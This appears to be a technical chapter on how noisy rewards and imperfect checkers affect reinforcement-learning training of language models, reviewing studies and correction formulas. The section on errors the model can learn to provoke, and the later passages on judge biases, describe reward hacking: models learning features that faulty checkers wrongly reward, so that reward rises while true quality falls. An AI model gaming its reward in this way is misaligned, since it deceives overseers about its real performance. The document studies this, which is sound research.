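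The arithmetic of J and the distinction between random errors and errors that the model can learn to provoke also apply to human feedback. The error rates that models tolerate carry over much less well. A checker scores every answer the model writes, about 200,000 in a typical run described below, so random errors have many chances to cancel. People judge only a small share of answers, and a reward model trained on their judgements usually scores the rest and repeats its mistakes. A language model that withstands 30% flipped checker verdicts may therefore fail with 30% wrong human labels.

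### Scoring answers against each other

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and the checker gives each one a reward r, usually 0 or 1. The method then turns each reward into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from only the answers to that problem, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Most versions also clip each update, which limits how far one step can change the model. Some add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

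Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the checker mistakenly accepts one wrong answer, the three accepted answers get 1.29 each and the other five get −0.77. Training then pushes the model towards the wrong answer as hard as towards each of the two correct ones. If the checker accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

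Subtracting the mean also cancels the surplus of false praise that can keep the corridor robot from docking, because every answer in the group receives the same surplus on average. The remaining difference between good and bad answers is proportional to J, though Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact only when the result isn't divided by the standard deviation.

### J as direction and speed

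Rad and colleagues worked out how J governs learning under GRPO. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly, and σ the standard deviation of the received rewards. If the groups are large, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η sets the size of the training steps. As with simpler learners, the sign of J decides whether the model improves. In this idealised model, any positive J eventually leads to the same result as a perfect checker, and noise affects only how long that takes. The factor (1 − p)² also means that training can't help with a problem the model never solves, however good the checker is.

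Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. With symmetric flips of 25%, the formula gives exactly twice as many for a problem the model gets wrong half the time. But the delay grows as the model improves, because σ shrinks towards zero with a perfect checker and stays large with a noisy one. When the model gets 10% of its answers wrong, it learns about a third as fast as with a perfect checker, and when it gets 1% wrong, about a ninth as fast. A run with a fixed number of steps may therefore end with a lower score, even though the model could eventually reach the same score with more training.

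These delays look milder than the 1/J² growth in feedback given earlier because Rad and colleagues' formula assumes that chance has already averaged out. The 1/J² growth is in the number of rewards needed to tell good actions from bad ones despite chance. Groups in real training contain perhaps 4 to 16 answers, too few for chance to average out fully, so training can be slower than the formula predicts.

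The speed depends on the type of error as well as on J. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the coding experiments, accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. The formula gives a possible reason. Suppose a strict checker accepts 10% of wrong programs and rejects 60% of right ones, while a lenient checker accepts 60% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of right ones. Both have J = 0.3. On a problem that the model gets wrong 85% of the time, σ is 0.35 with the strict checker and 0.48 with the lenient one, so the model learns about a third faster with the strict one. The lenient checker has the same advantage on a problem that the model gets right 85% of the time. Since accuracies were around 20%, most of the problems were probably hard ones, on which the model learns faster with the strict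 checker.

### Flipping 40% of the problems

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. They used PPO, an older method that uses a second neural network, instead of a group average, to estimate how good an answer should be. For a randomly chosen share of problems, they flipped the rewards for all four answers to each problem, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1.

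On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 test problems, the model's accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% without flips. With 40% of the problems flipped, it reached 72.02%. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. On two harder tests, the results fluctuated so much that the peak was higher with 20% flips than with none, which suggests that differences of a point or two don't mean much.

The tolerance depended heavily on the model. A smaller Qwen model tolerated noise about as well as the larger one, but Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips in the same study. J was 0.4 in that run, so the noise should only have slowed learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning, and Llama also did poorly without any noise. The 40% tolerance was therefore shown only for two Qwen models on one type of task, and other models can fail well before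 J reaches zero.

In another experiment, Lv and colleagues stopped checking the answers and rewarded the model only for using common phrases of step-by-step reasoning. Its score still peaked at 70.21%, close to the earlier 72%. The score later fell because the model's reasoning became so long that the software cut it off before the final answer. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning that the model already learned in its original training.

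If so, most of the rise from 5% is weak evidence about the effect of noise. Checking the answers added only 5.6 points to the score from the phrases alone (75.85 − 70.21), and flipping 40% of the problems lowered the score by 3.8 points (75.85 − 72.02). The flips therefore removed about two thirds of the benefit of a correct checker. This comparison is rough because it uses the best score from each run, but it shows how a large gain from a low starting point can hide a serious loss.

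MATH-500 is also an unreliable benchmark for Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, gained 21.4 points on it from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo, two other model families, gained little or got worse. When given the first 60% of each problem, the same Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of them before. Researchers still disagree about whether memorization, the clipping rule or general model strength explains the gains from random rewards.

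### Shared flips and independent flips

Lv and colleagues flipped whole problems because they believed that flipping single answers would make correct rewards rarer and slow learning only a little. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested both kinds of flip in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and found the opposite.

They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO to write short Python programs. Each of the 374 training problems had three tests, and the reward was the share of tests a program passed, minus a small penalty if the response contained no program. The model wrote 16 programs per problem. A flip reversed every test result for all 16, and each time a problem came up, the software randomly decided again whether to flip its results.

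After clean training, the model scored 0.890 on 90 other problems, averaged over two late evaluations. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the score fell by less than one point (0.01 on this scale) on average. It fell by 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. The peak score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. Each figure comes from three to six runs, so the estimates are imprecise. At 20% flips, the 95% interval extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues therefore claim no general tolerance threshold.

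The tolerance for shared flips follows from the GRPO formula. Replacing every r with 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is

(1 − e) × A + e × (−A) = (1 − 2e) × A

At e = 0.2, the training update still points in the right direction on average, with 60% of its original strength. Training on many problems over many steps also helps. With 48 problems per step, each problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps, and the flips were redrawn each time, which let them cancel out. The 60% figure does not account for clipping or for the penalty for missing programs, which was never flipped.

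Independent flips were more harmful than flips shared by the whole group. Flipping 10% of single programs or single test results lowered the peak score by 3.0 to 4.6 points in Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, another model of similar size. Flipping one test for the whole group at the same rate lowered it by 0.7 and 1.4 points. These comparisons rest on one or two noisy runs each, but independent flips did more harm in all four.

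Groups of equally good answers may explain much of this. Suppose all 16 programs are correct. Every program then has an advantage of zero, whether the rewards are clean or all flipped together, because the rewards are equal. With independent flips of 10%, the chance that all 16 verdicts stay correct is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so about four in five of these groups produce a false contrast. If the checker rejects one of the 16, that program gets an advantage of −3.9 and the others get +0.26. The false contrasts have no consistent direction, but they add large random errors to the training updates, and they become more common as the model improves and more of its groups are entirely correct.

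The average error rate in human feedback is therefore not enough to predict how much the errors will harm training. A rater who misreads the instructions for one task and reverses every verdict on it causes a shared error, while occasional misclicks cause independent ones. At the same rate, independent errors can harm training more if the training method compares answers within a group.

Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but their design can't show which do more harm. In each group, one random draw determined whether to reject all passes and another whether to accept all failures. If exactly one of these happened, all rewards in the group were equal and the model learned nothing from that group. If both happened, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of each outcome, so any difference in the results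 must come from chance or from the penalty for missing programs.

### Good enough or destructive

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the title of Plesner and colleagues' paper. They left the checker unchanged but replaced the correct reference answer for each of 12,769 mathematics problems with a wrong one that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. They then trained that model with GRPO.

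Zhu and Kang started with a data set from *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that supposedly contained only wrong answers. After rechecking it with language models and by hand, they removed 16.4% of the problems, mostly because the "wrong" answer was correct but written differently, or because the problem had several valid answers. Training on the remaining wrong answers gave a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on clean data, and about the same as the score from rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format. Using random numbers as reference answers made the model worse than it was before training.

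They also tested human mistakes. In a public collection of questions paired with database queries, they found errors in 372 of 600 sampled reference queries (62%) and corrected them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7–12.1% lower when trained on the original queries than on the corrected ones. This is the closest of these experiments to ordinary human error, though the people wrote reference solutions rather than judging the model's answers.

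| Study | Error | Share affected | Models and task | Loss compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All rewards for a problem flipped | 40% of problems | Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 3.8 points at the peak |
| Plesner and colleagues | All rewards for a problem flipped | 20% of groups | Qwen3 8B, short programs | Under 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues | All rewards for a problem flipped | 30% of groups | Qwen3 8B, short programs | About 2 points |
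| Plesner and colleagues | Single programs or test results flipped | 10% | Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, short programs | 3.0–4.6 points at the peak |
| Zhu and Kang | Model's own mistakes as reference answers | 10% of problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 1.5 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Model's own mistakes as reference answers | 100% of problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 9.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Human mistakes in reference queries | 62% of questions | Five models, database queries | 5.7–12.1% |

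Gupta and Joshi resolve the dispute by distinguishing random flips from wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes. The distinction probably matters because random flips vary between passes through the data, while a wrong reference answer stays the same, so repetition reinforces it. Zhu and Kang took their wrong reference answers from the model's own output, so the model already tended to write them. During training, its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong references than on the correct ones, because matching its old mistakes was easier than solving the problems.

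Their main objection to Lv and colleagues is similarly that real checkers apply fixed rules, so an experiment that flips verdicts at random doesn't represent them. This objection is to the relevance of the 40% result, not its correctness. Plesner and colleagues likewise say their flips do not represent a checker with permanent blind spots.

The percentages in the two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Flipping a problem gives it a J of −1, since wrong answers earn 1 and right ones earn 0. A wrong reference answer is milder because, although it rejects all correct answers, it accepts only the wrong answers that happen to match it. If 30% of the model's wrong answers match, the J for that problem is 1 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.3. With 62% of problems flipped, the average J would be −0.24, and training should make a model steadily worse. With 62% of the reference queries wrong, the models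 lost 5.7–12.1%. A faulty query may also sometimes return the right result.

However, the type of error does not fully explain the disagreement, since the two sides report similar losses at similar error rates. With half of the reference answers wrong, Zhu and Kang's models lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500, while Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of the problems flipped. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call such a loss small or destructive. Lv and colleagues compare it with a gain of about 70 points, and Zhu and Kang compare it with the result of training on clean data.

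Random errors can also be harmful. Independent random flips at a 10% rate harmed Plesner and colleagues' models more than 10% wrong reference answers, a fixed error, harmed Zhu and Kang's. Neither group tested both types of error on the same model and task at the same rate, so differences in models, tasks and training settings could explain part of the gap. Random flips also ruined Llama-3.1-8B. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025) trained models for a fixed time with a KL penalty and no clipping. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips in that study lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

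### Errors the model can learn to provoke

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors in the same set-up. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums with decimals, using a variant of GRPO. Because the answers were easy to check perfectly, they could introduce one kind of error at a time and track the true score throughout. With a perfect checker, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%.

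Random false positives and false negatives, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly delayed learning, and the models ended up with about the same score as after clean training. However, Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo's final score was lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

Systematic false negatives also mainly delayed learning. If a checker rejects correct answers that have a certain feature, the model gets no reward for that feature and stops producing it. In an extreme test, the checker at first rejected almost every correct answer because of how the models wrote it. The models found other ways of writing, or of getting past the faulty rule, and then began to improve. But if a checker rejects every answer on one subject, the model gets no information about that subject, however it writes.

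Systematic false positives were much more dangerous. The checker accepted wrong answers that had a certain feature, which the model could learn to produce. In some runs, the true score rose for a while and then stopped improving. This happens in GRPO because once nearly all answers have the feature, the checker accepts nearly all of them, so the rewards within each group are equal and the advantages are zero. In other runs, the model became worse than it was at the start. Gupta and Joshi report final scores from three runs of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% after a plateau and 0.6% after a collapse.

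Training could collapse even when the checker made very few false positives at the start, because rewarding the feature made it more common. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the feature appeared before training and on whether answers with it were better or worse than the model's other answers. They measured the second factor as the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers with the feature. When a feature was common and went with poor answers, rewarding it taught the model to give poor answers, and training collapsed. Rare features that went with poor answers usually disappeared because correct answers, which the checker also rewarded, replaced them. Features that went with good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, since the model could have the feature and still solve the problem, and rare ones spread along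 with the good answers.

Making the checker more accurate could make the outcome worse. In one test, Egashira and colleagues removed half of the false positives, leaving only those that erred in one direction. This lowered the initial error rate, but the models ended with lower true scores, especially OLMo. The removed errors had roughly balanced the remaining ones, which now pushed the models steadily away from the right answer.

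Occasionally using a perfect checker helped. When it was used on one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing a collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the model usually kept producing the feature while also learning to solve the problem.

Less artificial checkers show similar behaviour. Plesner and colleagues replaced the program tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a large judge, the trained model peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a small judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. With only one run per judge, this is weak evidence about judge size, but exploitable false positives would produce this pattern of rising rewards and falling quality. Gupta and Joshi cite another comparison in which judges that were right at least 92% of the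 time improved a model, while judges that were right at most 81% of the time made it worse than before training. If half of the answers were correct, 81% accuracy would mean a J of 0.62, which should have been more than enough to improve the model if the errors had been random.

### From wrong comparisons to wrong rewards

Most reward models that learn from people's choices between two answers rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

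P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If people prefer A 90% of the time, the reward gap between A and B is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. Now suppose that each choice has a probability e of arriving reversed, because of a misclick, a lapse of attention or a mistake in the software. The recorded share of choices for A becomes e + (1 − 2e) × P, which is the formula for 0/1 rewards with J = 1 − 2e. A reward model that fits the recorded choices learns a smaller gap. With 20% of the choices reversed, the gaps change as follows:

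| True share preferring A | Gap without reversals | Recorded share | Gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

The learned rewards rank answers correctly as long as fewer than half of the choices are reversed, but large gaps shrink more than small ones. If 20% are reversed, the learned gap can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however bad B is. A dangerous answer therefore scores only slightly lower than a clumsy one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which undoes uniform shrinkage but can't restore the lost distance between bad and very bad answers.

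These figures assume plenty of comparisons. With fewer, reversed choices also make the order of the answers less certain. At 20% reversals, the reward model needs roughly 2.8 times (1/0.6²) as many comparisons to distinguish similar answers as precisely as with no reversals.

A reward model's error rate can be lower than the share of reversed choices in its training data. The model fits many similar comparisons at once, so random reversals partly cancel, and a model trained on 20% wrong labels can be right more than 80% of the time. Testing it on equally noisy labels understates its accuracy. If 10% of the test labels are wrong and a reward model agrees with 85% of them, its true accuracy is about 94%, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels.

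Training a reward model can also turn some random errors in the labels into systematic errors in the reward. A single misclick affects only one comparison, but if several misclicks happen to favour long answers to medical questions, the reward model may give long medical answers a slightly higher score every time. Labels that are biased to begin with, such as those from chatbot users who reward compliance with harmful requests, have the same effect more strongly.

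Lv and colleagues tested how much a reward model's accuracy matters, but did not reverse any labels. They used HelpSteer3, a collection of about 40,000 open-ended questions, each with two answers that people had rated for helpfulness. They took reward models from different stages of training that agreed with 85%, 75% and 65% of the ratings on held-out questions, and used each to train a Qwen-2.5-7B model for 200 steps. They then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers to 200 questions, with each pair shown in both orders.

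The language model trained with the 85%-accurate reward model beat the one trained with the 75%-accurate reward model by only 4 percentage points (wins minus losses). It beat the one trained with the 65%-accurate reward model by much more. Human evaluators broadly agreed with GPT-4o. Lv and colleagues point out that the drop from 85% to 65% more than doubles the mistakes, from 15 to 35 in every 100. If half of the answers count as better ones, the three accuracies correspond to J values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

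The weaker reward models had seen less training, so they may have relied on crude signs of quality. Learning from faulty labels is a different problem, so these results don't show that a quarter of human labels can be wrong without much harm. Smaller language models were also less tolerant of reward errors. The training of Qwen-2.5-3B collapsed on the same questions with ordinary reward models.

Two hundred training steps may also be too few to reveal exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers built eight known biases into language-model judges. Models trained with these judges began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Gupta and Joshi also cite a model trained with a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased its answers without changing the content, 43% of the gain in reward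 disappeared, so that part of the gain came from the wording.

Methods designed to handle noisy preferences can fail when the errors depend on what people are comparing. Gupta and Joshi report that noise tied to features of the behaviour significantly worsened the performance of a leading noise-resistant method in some settings, where a method with no protection against noise often did better.

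## Correcting rewards from estimated error rates

Once an audit has measured how often a feedback channel is wrong, software can use those error rates to adjust the rewards before the agent learns from them. The adjustment makes the errors cancel on average, but it doesn't identify which individual rewards are wrong.

### Undoing the average error

For 0/1 rewards with random errors, the average received reward is ρ+ + J × intended. Solving this for the intended reward gives the correction:

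corrected reward = (received reward − ρ+) / J

Wang and colleagues brought this formula into reinforcement learning in 2018, adapting a 2013 method for training classifiers on wrong labels. With the rates from the audit of 200 reactions, ρ+ = 0.20 and ρ− = 0.12, J is 0.68. A received 1 becomes 0.80/0.68 = 1.18 and a received 0 becomes −0.20/0.68 = −0.29. The averages are then right:

- bad action: 0.20 × 1.18 + 0.80 × (−0.29) ≈ 0
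- good action: 0.88 × 1.18 + 0.12 × (−0.29) ≈ 1

Dividing by J multiplies the variance of the rewards by 1/J², which is 2.16 here, so the variance for a bad action rises from 0.16 to 0.35. The gap in average reward between good and bad actions also grows, from 0.68 to 1, so the correction neither adds nor removes information. An agent that only has to decide which of two actions earns more needs as many rewards as it did before the correction.

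The correction helps when the size of the reward matters. With 10% symmetric flips, the corridor robot preferred pacing (worth 1) to docking (worth 0.91) because it collected a false 0.1 at every step. After correction, a pacing step earns 0 on average and docking is worth 0.9 again. With 30% flips, noise had shrunk the trainer's preference for the left door to 0.4, less than the socket's task reward of 0.5. The correction restores the preference to 1, so the robot goes left.

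For more than two reward levels, Wang and colleagues invert the whole confusion matrix, which gives one corrected value for each received level. An inverse doesn't always exist. In the earlier example, software scored every calm "fine" as 1 instead of 0.5 and half of all delighted shrieks as 0 instead of 1. Because it never returned 0.5, three intended levels arrived as two, and no correction can separate them. If it scored one "fine" in five correctly and made no mistakes with criticism, an inverse would exist, but a received 1 would become 2 and a received 0.5 would become −5.5. These values are right on average, but an agent would need a lot of feedback for the errors to average out. To reduce the variance, Wang and colleagues suggest mixing corrected and uncorrected rewards, though this leaves some of the bias.

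### Results in simple control tasks and games

When the error rates are unknown, the agent starts with uncorrected rewards. Once it has collected enough of them, it estimates the confusion matrix by treating the most frequent reward as correct, as described earlier. It keeps updating the matrix during training.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where each step earns +1 and the best possible score is 200. The noise turned some of the +1 rewards into −1. At a noise setting of 0.7, five algorithms scored between 12 and 57 without correction, between 87 and 195 with the true error rates, and between 83 and 191 with estimated rates.

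This task suits the method. If 70% of the rewards become −1, a step earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so an uncorrected agent does best by dropping the pole as soon as possible. That reading makes the success with estimated rates harder to explain, because the most frequent reward would usually be wrong.

They also trained agents on Atari games with PPO. These are the average scores at a noise setting of 0.3:

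| Game | Uncorrected | Corrected, true rates | Corrected, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| *Carnival* | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
| *Phoenix* | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| *Seaquest* | 409 | 728 | 262 |

The paper summarises the last column as an 80.8% improvement. That figure compares the sums of the five scores, and about 70% of the gain comes from *Carnival*. With estimated rates, *Phoenix* did not improve and *Seaquest* got worse. Each result averages three training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

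### Learning the reward from the situation

The matrix correction uses only the received number. If a robot receives "bad" after an action that has earned praise fifty times, it still gets the full corrected penalty. The Distributional Reward Critic, which Chen and colleagues first posted in 2024, also takes the situation into account. A neural network uses the state, the action and the next state to predict how likely the received reward is to fall into each of several equal intervals. The method then moves the received reward into the most likely interval. With five intervals between 0 and 1, a received 0.9 becomes 0.5 if the middle interval is predicted to be the most likely.

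This method relaxes several of Wang and colleagues' requirements. The rewards can be continuous, and the agent doesn't have to return to exactly the same state, because the network generalises between similar ones. A more general version estimates the range of rewards and the number of intervals. It trains several networks with different numbers of intervals and looks for the point beyond which more intervals no longer increase the prediction error. The method also doesn't divide by J, so it avoids inflating the variance.

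Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper, with three interval sizes and four noise levels. Both versions of the critic came first, or within 5% of first, in 44 of the 48 settings. The best competing method, which predicts the average received reward, did so in 11 or 12. The matrix correction did well on two of the bodies but worse than uncorrected PPO on the other two, even though it had the true confusion matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest that its performance suffered because it ignored the situation and because nobody could tune its scaling setting without seeing the true rewards.

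The noise in these tests favoured the critic because the correct interval remained the most likely one. Even at the highest level, where 70% of rewards moved to a randomly chosen wrong interval, the correct interval kept 30% and each of the five wrong ones received only 14%. If one particular wrong reward is more common than the right one, the critic learns the wrong reward. A confusion matrix from an audit can handle that case. The critic would also have trouble when the outcome itself varies by chance, as with the socket with a loose contact, because it treats the less frequent reward as an error.

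### Backward and forward corrections for language models

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, applied two corrections to automatic checkers of mathematics answers. Their backward correction is the formula above. The forward correction leaves the reward alone and changes the weight with which each answer influences training. A positive weight makes an answer more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely:

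- accepted answer: weight ρ−
- rejected answer: weight ρ− − 1

With ρ− = 0.12, these weights are 0.12 and −0.88. For a correct answer, the average is 0.88 × 0.12 − 0.12 × 0.88 = 0. For a wrong answer, it is 0.20 × 0.12 − 0.80 × 0.88 = −0.68, or −J. On average, training therefore makes wrong answers less likely and doesn't directly reward or penalize correct ones. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, correct answers become more likely as a result. The false positive rate affects only the size of this effect, so the designer can choose the weights without knowing it.

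The average direction doesn't depend on ρ− either. The forward weights are the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 minus a constant 0.88, and subtracting the same constant from every answer's weight doesn't change the average update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the constant matters in practice because batches are small and training also uses clipping and a KL penalty.

The method estimates ρ−, the checker's false negative rate, through appeals. A rule-based checker scores all answers, and a small language model called TinyV rechecks a random 10% of those it rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. TinyV rechecks about 60 and overturns 10, which suggests that about 100 answers were wrongly rejected in total. The estimated ρ− is therefore 100/(100 + 400) = 20%. The software repeats this at every training step and averages the result with earlier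 estimates, so the estimate follows changes as the model improves. The method assumes that the rule-based checker accepts almost no wrong answers. Any wrong answers that TinyV accepts would inflate the estimate of ρ−.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Shifting all the rewards changes the mean by the same amount, and rescaling them changes the standard deviation by the same factor, so neither affects the advantages. In the earlier group of eight answers, the two accepted ones had an advantage of 1.73 and the other six −0.58. If the accepted answers get a reward of 1.18 instead of 1 and the others get −0.29 instead of 0, the mean is 0.07 and the standard deviation 0.64. The advantages are then (1.18 − 0.07)/0.64 = 1.73 and (−0.29 − 0.07)/0.64 ≈ −0.58, the same as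 before apart from rounding.

In the backward version, Cai and colleagues therefore subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes ρ+ again, leaving the uncorrected difference multiplied by 1/J. In the forward version, they use the weights directly, without subtracting a group average or dividing by the standard deviation. If the checker rejects all eight answers, each gets −0.88, whereas GRPO would give each an advantage of zero.

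Cai and colleagues added 10% false positives and 20% false negatives to a checker's verdicts. The backward and forward corrections both brought Qwen and Llama models close to the results of clean training. They also tested one Llama model on school science questions unrelated to its training. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training on uncorrected noisy rewards, but was 73.8% with the backward correction and 74.2% with the forward one.

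They then used the rule-based checker's real errors. The table shows the average percentage of problems that each model solved on a single attempt, over six mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | Checker alone | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
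| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Given eight attempts at each problem, two of the four models did slightly worse with the correction than with the checker alone. Using appeals only to restore rejected answers lowered the single-attempt score of three models, possibly because TinyV also approved some wrong answers.

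These comparisons change two things at once, because the corrected runs also drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A run that dropped the division but left the noisy rewards uncorrected would show how much the correction itself contributes. In the uncorrected runs with added noise, J was 0.7, which should mainly slow learning, yet the Llama model lost 30 points on unrelated questions. Those runs may have been unstable for reasons that the error rates don't explain.

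#### Adjusting the division instead

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, still divide by a standard deviation, but they use an estimate of what it would have been without noise. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the channel's errors are expected to add. In the group of eight, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 instead of 0.64, and the advantages grow to about 3.1 and −1.0.

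The variance estimate is unreliable in small groups. If the checker accepts only one of eight answers, the estimate is −0.09, but a variance can't be negative. The method then substitutes a small positive number, and the result depends heavily on the number chosen. With 0.01, the accepted answer would get an advantage of about 13, compared with 2.6 in ordinary GRPO. That answer may well be wrong, because a checker with a 20% false positive rate accepts an average of 1.6 answers when all eight are wrong.

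El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used either random flips or real reward models whose scores they had converted to 0 or 1. Accuracy was as follows, in percent:

| Source of errors | No correction | Corrected rewards, ordinary division | Corrected rewards, adjusted division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.1 | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
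| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

The ordinary division cancels the correction, so the first two columns describe the same method, and the differences between them, up to 3.7 points, are probably due to chance. The paper instead interprets the middle column as evidence that correcting the rewards alone makes training worse. The adjusted division gained 2.2 to 2.8 points over no correction, which is less than the largest of those differences. It gained in all three comparisons, but the experiment is too small to establish that the gains are real.

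#### What the correction does to the KL penalty

The evidence is more consistent for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. The correction improved accuracy by 0.1 to 15.5 points in all 22 comparisons that El Mansouri and colleagues report. One of the largest gains was for Llama-3.2-1B with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, where the correction raised accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%.

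In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's mean reward removes ρ+, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This can matter because the KL penalty doesn't shrink when noise weakens the reward. Without the correction, training until reward and penalty balance multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If a model starts with 20% correct answers and β is 0.2, it ends at 97% with a perfect checker (J = 1) but at 65% with J = 0.4.

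Noise only delays learning under Rad and colleagues' formula, which has no such penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy. Dividing the rewards by J restores the balance between reward and penalty, but so does reducing β from 0.2 to 0.08. A designer could find that value by tuning, without knowing the error rates.

That may also explain why the corrected Llama model did better than the same model trained on clean rewards, which reached 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction helps the model generalise. A simpler possibility is that the penalty was too strong or the training steps were too small for this model, in which case larger advantages would also have helped with clean rewards.

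### When the estimated rates are wrong

For a language model that gives one answer per problem, mistakes in the estimated rates mostly change the size of the training steps. Cai and colleagues deliberately gave their corrections wrong rates. The backward correction still worked when they underestimated the noise, but its results got worse as they overestimated it. Overestimating the noise made the assumed J too small, which made the corrected rewards too large. Errors in ρ− hardly affected the forward correction.

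A robot that acts over many steps is more vulnerable, because a wrong ρ+ leaves a false reward or penalty at every step. Suppose the channel flips 10% of the corridor robot's rewards but the designer assumes 20%. A neutral step then earns (0.1 − 0.2)/0.6 = −0.17 on average, and docking earns 1.17. If the dock is ten neutral steps away, the expected return from going there is −0.68 with γ = 0.9. The robot instead learns to fall down a nearby staircase, because that ends the episode immediately with an expected return of −0.17.

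The sample used to estimate the error rates also has to resemble what the agent does in training. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong test answers by changing numbers in correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of these altered answers, but it may accept more of a model's own mistakes, which are often more plausible. They calculate that their sample of 747 correct and 747 wrong answers estimates J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. This margin accounts for sampling error but not for any difference between altered answers and natural mistakes.

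The correction becomes useless as J approaches zero. At J = 0.05, it multiplies the variance by 400. An audit of 200 reactions has a standard error of around 0.05 or more, so it could easily produce a negative estimate of J, and dividing by that would turn praise into criticism. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, the correction still improved Dr. GRPO's accuracy at J = 0.1, but left it far below that of clean training. For Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 56.3%, compared with 74.3% with clean rewards.

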